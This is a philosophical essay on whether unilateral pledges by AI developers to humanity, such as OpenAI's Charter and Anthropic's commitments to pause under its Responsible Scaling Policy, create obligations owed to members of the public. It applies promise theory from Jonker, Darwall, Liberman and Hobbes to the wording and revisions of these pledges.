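# Whether unilateral pledges to humanity create directed moral obligations

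## Promises, claims and what it means to owe something to someone

A pledge to humanity is a public commitment made without negotiation, whose stated beneficiary is everyone. Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have made such pledges. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a Charter in 2018 that contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary has to put another party's interests ahead of their own, as a trustee does for a child who has inherited money. OpenAI did not ask people whether they wanted this commitment, and most have never read the Charter. They bear risks from AI development whether or not they agreed to, and are referred to here as the exposed public.

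Suppose OpenAI one day ignored the sentence and ran its technology for the benefit of a few shareholders. Many people would think the company had done wrong. It is harder to say whether it would have wronged a schoolteacher in Nairobi who had never heard of the Charter. She might have a complaint of her own, because the company had failed to give her something it owed her, or she might only be able to disapprove, as anyone might of a stranger's broken word.

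Moral philosophers describe this difference in terms they worked out mostly by studying promises between two people. A promisor takes on an obligation to do something by telling another person, the promisee, that she is taking it on. (Philosophers disagree about whether he must also hear the promise and accept it.) The obligation is directed, meaning that the promisor owes it to the promisee and wrongs him if she breaks it. He holds a claim, or claim right, against her. He can also release her from the obligation by telling her that she need not perform it. An undirected obligation is owed to nobody in particular, but it is still wrong to break. Either kind of obligation can be pro tanto, meaning that it is real but can be outweighed by a stronger consideration. For example, a house fire can outweigh the obligation to keep a lunch date.

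Promissory obligations have two further peculiarities, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes at the start. People take them on voluntarily and owe them only to those they have promised. By contrast, everyone has the duty not to harm without choosing it, and owes it to everyone alike. A pledge to humanity is odd because it looks like a mixture of the two. A company takes it on by choice, as with a promise, but the other party is everyone, as with the duty not to harm.

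### Why standing to benefit is not enough

The philosopher Julian Jonker, in *Contractualist Justification and the Direction of a Duty* (2019), imagines promising Stephanie that he will help her move apartments. He then ought to help, and he owes it to her to do so. Talya may also gain if he turns up, but he promised her nothing and does not owe her the help.

Jonker adds that if he has led Talya to rely on his keeping his promise to Stephanie, knowing that Talya will suffer a great burden if he breaks it, he may well owe it to Talya too. This second obligation would arise from what he led Talya to expect, and the promise itself would still be to Stephanie.

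The strength of someone's interest also does not settle whom the promisor owes. Stephanie may care little about the help, or even hope that it never comes, while her sister Nathalie cares a lot because it would spare her from having to help. Hedahl (2013), in *The Significance of a Duty's Direction*, gives a similar example. He has promised a couch to Lauren for her new apartment, and she has promised her old, worn one to Greg if the new one arrives. Greg has no couch, so he plainly has the most at stake, but Hedahl still owes the couch to Lauren and not to Greg.

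Everyone would gain if an AI developer kept a pledge to benefit everyone, but that alone only puts them in Talya's position. To be in Stephanie's position, a person must be someone to whom the developer made the pledge, and a pledge posted on a company's own website does not make clear to whom it was made.

In the same paper, Jonker also points out that many directed obligations need no promise, so a company can owe strangers something before it has promised them anything. Jonker owes it to the pedestrian crossing the street to drive carefully, and he owes it to people he has never met to take reasonable steps to limit the harm his activities do to their health. AI developers plausibly owe at least that much care to each person they expose to risk, whether or not they make a pledge. The pledge might add a claim to the further thing it describes, such as a share in the benefits.

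### One relation with two ends

The usual way to state the link between claims and directed obligations comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), A has a claim that B do something if and only if B has a duty to A to do it. An employee's claim to her wages and her employer's duty to pay her are the same relation, described from two sides. Such relations can involve more than two people, as when a child's claim against abuse pairs with a duty in every other person. Hohfeld's scheme also allows the reverse, though unusual, arrangement that a pledge to humanity would involve, in which one party has the duty and some eight billion people hold claims.

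A few philosophers doubt that duties owed to someone always pair with claims. Hedahl reports doubts in both directions: someone might owe a former student a letter of recommendation although the student has no claim to it, and people might have human rights to certain goods before anyone in particular has a duty to supply them. The pairing is least in doubt for promises, so this section assumes it. Its main limitation is that it does not help determine whether a given duty is owed to anyone.

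Michael Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?* (2004), sharpened the contrast by treating it as a difference in the form of moral judgements. In his example, someone might kill a woman named Sylvia to move up the waiting list for law school, or to harvest her organs and save five patients. The killer would wrong her in both cases, despite the good purpose in the second. Thompson calls judgements of this kind, which need two people, "bipolar", and contrasts them with judgements that need only one. Many later writers use "bipolar" for what other philosophers call "directed".

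| One-person (undirected) form | Two-person (directed) form |
|---|---|
| X did wrong in doing A | X wronged Y by doing A |
| X has a duty to do A | X has a duty to Y to do A |
| OpenAI has a duty to benefit humanity | OpenAI has a duty to humanity to benefit it |

The last row applies Thompson's forms to the Charter, and humanity appears in both columns, which shows how easily the two forms can be confused. If someone answers an unjustly intrusive question with a lie, the liar has reason for shame, in Thompson's view, but has not wronged the person who asked. That person enters the judgement only as part of the description of the act, and is "the occasion, not the victim" of the fault. Humanity could likewise enter a developer's obligation only as part of the description of what the developer has to do. The Charter's mission statement mentions humanity in this way, as part of the task, but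 its sentence about fiduciary duty names humanity as the party to whom the duty is owed. This wording is some evidence of what the company meant to take on, but a company can misdescribe its own obligations.

Thompson also retells an objection that A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon raised against John Rawls. Rawls explained the wrong of promise-breaking through a fair social practice, whose members must do their part if they accept its benefits. On that account, a broken promise gives every member the same ground for complaint, so the promisee has no special one. Thompson thinks Rawls could easily have fixed this by distinguishing practices that bind people to one another from those, like recycling, that bind them to produce a public good. The objection also applies to pledges to humanity, because an argument can show that breaking one is wrong without identifying anyone whom the breach wrongs.

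### Four marks of being owed something

Philosophers mainly cite four ways it matters to Stephanie that Jonker owes the help to her. She can demand it, and she can release him from it. If he stays at home without good reason, he wrongs her, whereas a rich person who gives nothing to charity may do wrong without wronging anyone in particular. Afterwards, she is the one who should receive his apology and any redress, and the one who can forgive him. Thompson's work is about the third feature, wronging. Other accounts try to explain what underlies it, and each relies on a different feature.

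Will theorists explain rights through the power to release someone from a duty. A right makes its holder, in H. L. A. Hart's phrase, a "small scale sovereign" over another person's duty, with the power to waive the duty, to enforce it or not after a breach, and to waive compensation. This account fits promises well, and Hart wrote in 1955 that a promisee has a temporary authority over the promisor's will in the matter they have settled. It has more trouble with other cases. Infants can waive nothing, yet people can wrong them, and nobody can waive the right not to be a slave. Jonker (2020), in *Directed Duties and Moral Repair*, adds the deathbed promise, which the promisor still seems to owe to the promisee after death has removed the promisee's power to cancel it. Jonker also describes the reverse case, in which someone can lift a duty that is not owed to them. A rule may forbid the police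 to search a home without a judge's consent. The judge can then lift the duty, but if the police owe it to anyone, they owe it to the resident. By the same reasoning, a regulator with the power to excuse an AI company from its pledge would not become the promisee by having that power.

Interest theorists start from the reason for the duty. For Joseph Raz, a person has a right when some aspect of her well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to a duty. This account allows infants to have rights, and it seems to support the exposed public's claim too, since everybody has an interest in how advanced AI turns out. But it gives rights to too many people. Someone whose spouse holds the winning lottery ticket has a powerful interest in the payout but no right that the lottery pay it, and Nathalie and Greg raise the same difficulty. In his 2019 paper, Jonker answers by replacing actual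 interests with generic ones, meaning the interests that a representative person in a given position could foreseeably and reasonably take. People in the position of promisee reasonably want assurance. Stephanie occupies that position, so Jonker owes her the help even if she happens not to care, while Nathalie does not occupy it, however much she cares. This seems to me common sense about promises, but it doesn't settle who occupies the position of promisee in a pledge to humanity, which is the hard part. Basing a universal claim on interests also raises a second difficulty. If people's interest in safe and widely shared AI is enough to ground the duty, the developer had that duty before it pledged anything.

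Jonker thinks that the two theories are not really rivals. Interest theorists explain why the help is owed to Stephanie and not to Talya, while will theorists explain what follows from its being owed to her. He supports this with the antecedence objection: we can't find out whether the duty is owed to Stephanie by checking whether she can waive it, because we have to know that it is owed to her before we can know that she can waive it. For the same reason, the marks of a claim, such as the power to waive, can't establish whether a pledge to humanity is owed to anyone. They are still a good check on an answer, since a supposed claim with none of them would be a claim in name only.

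In *Bipolar Obligation*, Stephen Darwall (2013) emphasizes the authority to demand. A promisee can insist on performance or let the matter drop, and can hold the promisor answerable to him personally. Jonker objects that other people can demand performance too. If he is having coffee with a friend when he should be carrying Stephanie's boxes, the friend can tell him to go. Darwall replies that the friend speaks with an authority that every member of the moral community shares, whereas Stephanie also has an authority of her own, to use at her discretion. Jonker finds this obscure. He thinks that unless someone can explain what the special authority consists in, it is only a new label for being owed something. The complaint seems fair, though the discretion to let the matter drop does give Stephanie something the friend lacks. Darwall also argues that a right does not depend on anyone's actually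 claiming it. People have a right that others not step on their feet even before they tell anyone to keep off. This helps the exposed public, because the silence of billions of people who have never heard of a pledge does not prove that they lack a claim.

Jonker's own proposal, in the 2020 paper, is based on moral repair. The person to whom one owes a duty is the proper recipient of apology and redress, and has the power to forgive independently of what anyone else does. He illustrates this power with a scene from the film *Amazing Grace*, in which the Duke of Clarence runs out of cash at cards and offers his slave as a stake, and the reformer William Wilberforce walks out. Wilberforce may one day forgive the Duke, but he would be wrong to do so without asking whether the Duke had made amends to the slave, whereas the slave could forgive the Duke without considering Wilberforce at all.

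On this view, not everyone who suffers from a breach is owed an apology. If Jonker fails to come, Stephanie may call another friend, who hurts her back on a heavy table. He may regret that, but he can refuse to pay for the physiotherapy. Jonker argues that where the harm to a third party is serious and foreseeable enough to call for an apology, there was already a separate duty to that person. The legal philosopher Nicolas Cornell disagrees. He holds that a liar can wrong an eavesdropper who acts on the lie and comes to harm, even though the liar had no duty to the eavesdropper to speak honestly. If Cornell is right, a developer that broke its pledge might wrong people who never had a claim to have it kept. The two views differ mainly over whether a wronged person must have had a claim beforehand, and less over whom a developer might wrong.

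Repair also works differently when something is owed to a group. Someone who has wronged a tribe or a corporation as a body cannot put things right by apologising to its members one at a time, since the membership keeps changing. Jonker proposes apologising to an officeholder who can receive the apology for the group, such as a spokesperson or a chief executive, but humanity has no such office.

### A broken promise as two breaches at once

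Darwall argues in *Why Obligations Can’t Be Bipolar (Directed) All the Way Down* that a single promise normally produces both a directed and an undirected obligation. If A promises B to do something, A owes it to B to do it, and A also has what Darwall calls an obligation "period", which is not owed to anyone. If A breaks the promise without excuse, A wrongs B and also does wrong. B can then seek compensation or forgive A, while anyone, including B, can blame A.

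Darwall compares this with the law. The victim of an assault decides whether to sue for damages, and if she chooses not to, other citizens generally cannot sue for her. The public authorities decide, on behalf of the people, whether to prosecute the attacker. One act can lead to both proceedings, and neither replaces the other.

His main argument for the undirected part starts from someone who has made conflicting promises to A and to B and can keep only one. She owes one performance to A and the other to B. She has to decide which obligation weighs more, but the weight of each obligation is not itself something she owes to A or B. So even if every particular obligation were directed, the verdict about what she must do, all things considered, would not be. The argument looks sound, and it matters in practice when an AI company has made contracts with investors and customers as well as a pledge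 to humanity. Proof that the public has a claim would show that the company must weigh it against the others, but not that the company must honour it on every occasion.

In Darwall's account, someone who wrongs another person also does wrong, other things being equal, but it is possible to do wrong without wronging anyone. Jonker's example is a man who fells a redwood for fun. He may wrong the people who would have enjoyed the tree, and can apologise to them. Even after they forgive him, he may rightly still feel guilty, because the tree had a value beyond their enjoyment. Public outrage at a broken pledge would therefore be poor evidence that anyone had a claim against the developer, since one would expect outrage even if the developer had broken only an undirected obligation.

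Some moral theories do not treat directed obligations as fundamental. Rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules whose adoption would do most good, can agree that a useful practice of promising gives promisees the standing to complain and to release the promisor. As Darwall points out, they treat that standing as part of a convention that people have an undirected obligation to respect. For them, whether a pledge to humanity creates a directed obligation depends on whether giving everyone that standing would be useful.

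### Two meanings of "owing"

De Kenessey (2024) argues in *Two concepts of directed obligation* that philosophers have used "obligation to" for two relations, which usually occur together but can occur separately. His example is a promise to send a colleague comments on a draft by Friday.

One relation involved in promising is the constraint relation. Suppose a man promises to send a colleague comments. The promise gives him a weighty reason to send them, which does not depend on how much good they will do. He has to keep his own promise, and getting other people to keep theirs does not discharge it. His colleague can usually release him from the promise. If she does not and he fails to send the comments, he owes her an explanation and some attempt to make up for it.

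The other is the accountability relation. The colleague can fittingly demand the comments, resent the promisor if he plays video games on Friday instead, and decide whether to forgive him.

De Kenessey considers a promisor who spends Friday at the hospital with his child because of a medical emergency. The promisor was right to break his promise, and resentment would be out of place, but he still owes an explanation and perhaps an extra-thorough set of comments as soon as possible. The promise still constrained him, but other reasons outweighed it. In de Kenessey's terms, a constraint is an input to the question of what someone ought to do, whereas fitting resentment depends on the output, the answer to that question. Hedahl observes that a demand is legitimate only if the other person must act, all things considered, although one can owe somebody something even when stronger reasons outweigh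 it. Both can be true on de Kenessey's distinction because they concern different relations.

Conversely, De Kenessey argues that considerations of welfare can make personal resentment fitting even where nobody has infringed a constraint right. If so, someone whom a reckless AI developer has endangered might fittingly resent it as an injured party, and not merely disapprove as a bystander, even if the company's pledge had given her no claim. Her justified resentment would not show that she was a promisee. A pledge might also give her a claim in the constraint sense that the developer could sometimes override without deserving her resentment, provided that it explained itself and tried to make amends. A promise is supposed to create, in the first place, a claim in the constraint sense, so that is the sense that matters for whether a pledge to humanity works like a promise.

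### What a pledge to humanity might create

There are five main possibilities. Some of them can be true together, since a directed obligation normally comes with an undirected one, and the same pledge might give more to one group of people than to another.

- A claim for each person. The schoolteacher in Nairobi stands where Stephanie stands. She can waive her own claim but not her neighbour's, and a breach wrongs each member of the exposed public separately.
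- A claim for humanity as one body. The developer owes performance to the whole of humanity, as it might owe something to a tribe or a corporation. The schoolteacher then has no more of a claim in her own name than a single shareholder has to collect the company's debts, and someone would need the standing to release the developer, or to accept its apology, on behalf of everyone.
- Claims for a few people only. Some people may have dealt with the developer directly, or changed their plans because of what it told them: an engineer who took a job there, perhaps, or a donor. They may have claims as promisees, or claims of the kind that Talya has if Jonker led her to rely on him. Everyone else would merely stand to benefit.
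- An undirected obligation. It is wrong for the developer to break its pledge, and anyone may blame it for doing so, but it does not owe performance to anybody. No promisee could release it, and no one could accept an apology as the person to whom it had owed the pledged benefits.
- No obligation. The pledge states an aim, or advertises one. People can learn from it what the developer intends, and can think less of the developer if it changes course, but dropping the aim is not in itself a wrong. The developer would still owe the schoolteacher whatever care it owed her before it published anything.

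## What AI developers have said to humanity, and whether it is a promise

A schoolteacher in Nairobi can be a promisee only if someone has made a promise. AI developers publish aims, forecasts and undertakings in the same document, so whether they are making a promise can vary from one sentence to the next.

### OpenAI's Charter, clause by clause

OpenAI's Charter dates from April 2018, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who has tracked some of the company's wording. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The company's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity.

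On its own, OpenAI's mission statement expresses a purpose, like a hospital's purpose of curing the sick. OpenAI adds that it will consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others to reach the same outcome, so the statement doesn't specify who must do what. The company has also treated the wording as its own to change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the versions in the company's tax filings. In 2016 OpenAI wanted to advance digital intelligence in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. By 2022 it wanted to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and the filing for 2024 dropped the word "safely". People criticised that last change, but few would say that OpenAI needed anyone's permission to revise the statement.

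OpenAI follows its mission with a stronger phrase, "we commit to the following principles". The philosopher Alida Liberman, in *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty*, distinguishes two senses of being committed to something. One is caring about it and working for it, as an activist is committed to social justice. The other is being in a position where one ought to do it. OpenAI's sentence "We are committed to doing the research required to make AGI safe" fits the first sense. The company sounds more like it is giving an undertaking when it commits to use any influence it gains over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

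OpenAI's sentence about a primary fiduciary duty to humanity is most naturally read as taking on that duty, although it is worded as a report of an existing one, much as "I owe you ten dollars" acknowledges a debt rather than creating it. OpenAI had no obvious earlier fiduciary duty to humanity to report, and the sentence appears under the heading phrase "we commit". The only conduct OpenAI attached to the duty was to always act diligently to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders that could compromise broad benefit.

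The clause on rival projects is much more specific. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. It wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project." It left the specifics to case-by-case agreements but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years. In a later post about preparing for AGI, OpenAI listed this clause, along with its cap on shareholders' returns and its control by a nonprofit, as part of a structure meant to align its incentives with a good outcome. Because OpenAI itself presented the clause as a restraint, outsiders have good reason to read it as one.

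The condition that would trigger the pledge is still loosely defined, because OpenAI did not say who would judge whether a rival was value-aligned. It presumably meant to judge for itself.

### The principles of April 2026

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a newer statement, *Our principles*, under the name of its chief executive, Sam Altman (Altman, 2026). It keeps the mission and sets out five principles: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It omits the fiduciary sentence and the clause on assisting a rival. The closest it comes to that clause is Altman's forecast that there will be periods when OpenAI needs to collaborate with governments, international agencies and other AGI efforts to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work."

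On adaptability, Altman writes that the only way to meet an unpredictable future is "to be prepared to update our positions as we learn more." He adds that OpenAI is a much larger force in the world than it was, and that it will be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles change.

The new statement did not clearly replace the old one. Altman does not mention the Charter, and OpenAI still had it on its website two months later, on 24 June 2026. The campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the Charter, including the commitment to stop and assist, among the things that survived the company's restructuring. But in its public policy agenda, published in June, OpenAI (2026) named the five new principles as the ones that guide its work.

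Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. That may be a good prediction of what the company will do, but it doesn't follow from the documents. If the clause was a promise, OpenAI could not cancel it by leaving it out of a later text, just as Jonker could not get out of helping Stephanie move by sending her a list of his weekend plans that didn't mention it. If OpenAI has dropped the clause, Altman's sentence about transparency is a reason for it to say so.

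### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its if-then commitments require the company to have stricter safeguards if a model passes a certain level of capability. The policy is less plainly addressed to humanity than the Charter. Still, version 3.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes the company's aim "from the perspective of the world at large" as making sure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs.

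GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that in earlier versions of the RSP, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording: in such a case, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models." When Anthropic loosened many details in October 2024, it wrote in its change log that it was maintaining its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards."

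Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, ended that. It separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Of the recommendations, Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." Its main reason is a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the risk to society depends on every leading developer, so if one paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

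In the accompanying announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. In biology, its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. Governments had moved slowly on AI safety. Some of the safeguards for later levels might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting a model against theft as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the later safeguards so that it could easily comply, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put the competitive reason more bluntly, saying that it made no sense to make unilateral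 commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

Anthropic replaced the old commitment partly with goals that it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and it will publicly grade itself against them. It also made some narrower commitments that depend on its competitors. It will delay development and deployment as needed, until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that nobody else soon will. This commitment applies only while it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and its own are weaker.

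Many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its commitments, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The complaint became more prominent on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories, who include the moral philosophers R. Jay Wallace and Niko Kolodny, accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI that it has called dangerous, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" even as it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". The statement had more than 1,000 signatories within a week, according to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center specifically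 accuses Anthropic of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, among other charges.

In February, Anthropic published the new policy and a long explanation on the same day, so the word "quietly" is hard to defend. The charge about courting people is more serious. If investors, employees and the public gave Anthropic their money, work or trust partly because of the old pledges, that would matter even if the pledges had never been promises.

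Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that on 30 November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the decision proactive. So Anthropic can still pause when it thinks it should, but a promise to pause would have given it a reason to do so even when it would rather not.

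### Telling a promise from an intention

Suppose a woman tells a host that she is planning to come to his party on Friday. She is free to change her mind, though perhaps she ought to warn him if she does, especially if he is buying food for her. If she had promised to come, a better party elsewhere would not be a good enough reason to stay away. Liberman uses a similar case to explain good faith: someone who promises to come but knows she will probably drop out if she hears of a cooler party has not committed herself firmly enough.

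Three conditions help to separate a promise from a statement of intention or an aim.

- The speaker communicates an intention to be bound. She need not use the word "promise", and her audience can also go by the setting and by how she later refers to what she said. If she says expressly that she is not binding herself, that normally settles the matter.
- What she undertakes is an act within her control. A farmer can promise to plant wheat in April, but it would be strange for him to promise rain.
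- The content is definite enough for something to count as a breach. It need not be exact. "I'll help you move" leaves the hours open, but someone who stays at home all day has clearly not done it.

| Clause | Intention to be bound | Within the developer's control | Definite enough | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018: AGI benefits all of humanity | Weak; it is a "mission" | No | No | Aim |
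| OpenAI, 2018: use its influence for the benefit of all, and avoid enabling harm | Yes, "we commit" | Mostly | Only for flagrant cases | Promise with vague edges |
| OpenAI, 2018: primary fiduciary duty to humanity | Fairly strong | Yes, as regards its own loyalty | Barely, apart from conflicts of interest | Acceptance of a duty of loyalty |
| OpenAI, 2018: stop competing with a safer project and assist it | Yes, "we commit" | Stopping, yes; assisting needs the rival's agreement | The act, yes; the trigger, roughly | Conditional promise |
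| Altman, 2026: resist the consolidation of power | Some, "we will" | Partly | No | Intention |
| Altman, 2026: be transparent about changes of principle | Some, "we will" | Yes | Yes | Modest promise |
| Anthropic, until February 2026: no training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Yes, "commitment" | Yes | Mostly, though the thresholds were ambiguous | Conditional promise, open to revision |
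| Anthropic, since February 2026: safety roadmap goals | No, expressly | Mostly | Often | Public goal |
| Anthropic, since February 2026: delay while clearly in the lead | Yes, under the heading "Commitment" | Yes | The act, yes; the trigger depends on its own judgement | Conditional promise with a wide exit |

Some of these readings are open to dispute. In 2026 Anthropic said that its roadmap goals were "not hard commitments", which would have been pointless if the word had never meant much. This is evidence against the sceptical view that companies use "commit" too freely for anyone to take it as a promise.

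The most ambitious clauses are the weakest promises. If these documents give the schoolteacher a promisee's claim, it is more likely a claim that a company stop, delay or disclose something than a claim to a share in the benefits of AGI. The main exception is OpenAI's commitment to use its influence for the benefit of all. That commitment is too vague to specify what she should get, but the company would plainly break it by using AGI to enrich a few people at everyone else's expense.

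### Outcomes that no developer can guarantee

The condition about control needs care because people do promise things that are partly outside their control, as politicians do in campaigns. Liberman gives four requirements for making such a promise permissibly: the promised act must be morally permissible, the promise must not deceive, the promisor must be firmly committed to keeping it, and she must have a realistic view of her own abilities. In Liberman's view, a promise that fails these requirements can still be a promise. One example is a promise to drive the getaway car for a robbery, though other philosophers deny that this is a promise. So a developer that pledges more than it can deliver may still be bound by a promise it should not have made.

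Liberman thinks that whether someone should make a promise they doubt they can keep depends largely on the source of the doubt. She imagines a farmer, MacDonald, who promises his farm to his daughter. He may doubt that he can keep the promise because the government might take the land for a highway. This is external uncertainty, and he can promise in good faith as long as his daughter knows of the risk. Or he may doubt it because his friends jeer at him for trusting a woman with the farm and he suspects that he will give in. This is internal uncertainty. Liberman argues that he either lacks real commitment or is fooling himself about his strength of will, and that either way he should not make the promise.

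Most of the doubt about whether AGI will benefit all of humanity concerns governments, competitors and the technology itself, which no one company controls. A developer could therefore promise in good faith to work for that outcome if it were open about the odds. The clause on assisting a rival is different because whether OpenAI would stop competing is mainly up to OpenAI. The obvious threat to that promise is that OpenAI would not want to stop when it was close to winning and had investors to repay. Liberman adds that a formal and public setting makes a promise more solemn and leaves less room for this kind of doubt. A charter addressed to the world is about as formal and public as a promise can get.

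Anthropic's reason for dropping its commitment is harder to classify. Other companies' behaviour is an external factor that made pausing more costly and, in Anthropic's view, possibly harmful, but it did not prevent Anthropic from pausing. Liberman discusses a candidate who promises one policy, reasonably comes to believe that the opposite is much better, and breaks her word. Liberman says this is not weakness of will, and that whether the candidate acts rightly depends on whether the other policy really is better. If Anthropic is right that a lone pause would leave the world less safe, it is in the candidate's position. If it dropped the commitment mainly because of commercial pressure, it is in the position of MacDonald with his friends. Outsiders can't easily tell which, because the presence of competitors is both Anthropic's argument against pausing alone and a commercial reason not to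 pause.

A promisor can promise less by promising only to try, as OpenAI does when it writes that it will "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI". Promising to try is reasonable for an uncertain technical project. But the philosopher Berislav Marušić, whom Liberman discusses, thinks it is always wrong when the act is entirely up to the promisor, because it misrepresents a choice as a matter of luck. A husband who promises to try to be faithful leaves himself room to be unfaithful. A company that promised to try not to release a model it knew to be unsafe would be doing much the same.

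The other way is to attach a condition. Someone who promises a picnic if the sun shines has no promissory obligation on a cloudy day, and she owes no apology for staying in. Liberman cites a dilemma from Marušić: if the conditions rule out every serious temptation to break the promise, it shows too little commitment, and if they don't, the uncertainty remains. Anthropic's new commitments have the first problem. It will delay when it is clearly ahead or when its competitors are careful too, which is when it has the least to lose by delaying. It has made no commitment to delay in the case that worried people most, a close race against careless competitors.

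Liberman advises promisors who doubt their own resolve to find outside help. Carmen Trutanich, a candidate for City Attorney of Los Angeles in 2008, promised not to run for higher office during his term, and pledged to place a full-page newspaper advertisement calling himself a liar if he did. He ran, but never placed the advertisement. Liberman suggests that he could have given the newspaper the money in advance, with permission to print. AI developers have begun to do a little of this. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic unilaterally committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like that of employees, and has begun working with them. The evaluators can discover a breach and perhaps report it, but they cannot make the company keep its word.

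### Keeping the right to revise

According to Semafor, one of Anthropic's board members described the old policy as "tying [ourselves] to the mast", a reference to Odysseus, who had his crew bind him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Unlike Odysseus, who could not untie himself, Anthropic could always change its policy, and it did so in February.

Thomas Hobbes gave the classic argument that someone who can release himself from an obligation is not bound at all. In *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign is not subject to the laws he makes, because he can repeal any law that troubles him, and someone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. Hobbes concludes that nobody can be bound to himself, because "he that can bind, can release". The same argument applies to pledges. If a developer may revise its pledge whenever it likes, it can remove any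 obligation just before it would have to fulfill it, so it never had one.

This seems right about an unlimited power of revision. A man who says "I promise to come, unless I decide not to" has promised nothing. But many promises with exceptions still bind, because the exceptions are limited. An exception can be limited to certain grounds, as when someone promises to come to dinner unless her child is ill. OpenAI's Charter contains an exception of this kind. It committed OpenAI to providing public goods, which at that time included publishing most of its AI research, but said that OpenAI expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication. Publishing less for those reasons would be consistent with the commitment, but publishing less to protect profits would break it.

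The limit can also be procedural. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting a separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company publishes each new version on or before the day it takes effect and records what has changed. Anthropic has revised the policy often, listing three further versions between April and the end of May 2026. A procedural limit makes the promise weaker, but Hobbes's argument does not rule it out. Anthropic has to follow the policy until it revises it, and it may not revise it in secret. People outside the company could therefore have at least a claim to notice.

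Exits that depend on the promisor's own opinion fall between those it can take at will and those that depend on facts others can check. Anthropic will delay until it no longer believes it has a significant lead, and nobody else can check what it believes. But people can't choose their beliefs, so a company that honestly thinks it is well ahead can't use this exit, even if it wants to. Altman's readiness to update OpenAI's positions "as we learn more" is similar but weaker, since almost any change of mind can be described as learning something.

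The critics seem to be right that Anthropic's old commitment to pause did not leave room for its own removal, although the wording is too loose for certainty. Their best evidence is the change log of October 2024, when Anthropic revised many details of the policy but presented the commitment not to train or deploy without safeguards as the part that stayed the same. People who read that could reasonably think that the company had kept the right to improve how it met the commitment, but not to drop it. In its defense, Anthropic can say that it always meant the policy to be a living document, that it gave notice and reasons, and that it acted before it reached the higher levels, where the commitment would have been hardest to keep.

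If they are right, acting before the conditions for pausing arose does not help Anthropic much. Suppose a man promises to drive his neighbour to hospital if she ever falls ill, then withdraws the offer while she is well. He has not yet failed to drive her, but she has not released him from the promise, and he still ought to take her if she falls ill next month. In the same way, a promise to pause would still bind Anthropic if the conditions for pausing arose, whatever its current policy contained.

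### When a company makes the promise

A company can promise only through people. Broadly, the speaker must be speaking for the company and not just for himself, and he must have the authority to commit it, or the company must have led its audience to think he does. A company's promise continues when its managers change, whereas a founder who promises in his own name to keep AI safe commits himself to using whatever influence he has, and can do little if he leaves.

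The developers' documents differ in how clearly they are statements by the company. Anthropic's policy is clearly an act of the company, since its board approves it. *Our principles* appeared on OpenAI's website under Altman's name alone, although he writes "we" throughout, and OpenAI adopted the principles in its policy agenda of June 2026. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, is more clearly a company statement because its byline is "Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, and OpenAI". Amodei's essay of the same month is on his personal website. In it he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Readers can fairly assume that a chief executive who says "we" is speaking for his company, but the sentence has not gone through the process that Anthropic requires for changes to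 its policy. It is safer to read it as Amodei's statement of what he expects the company to do.

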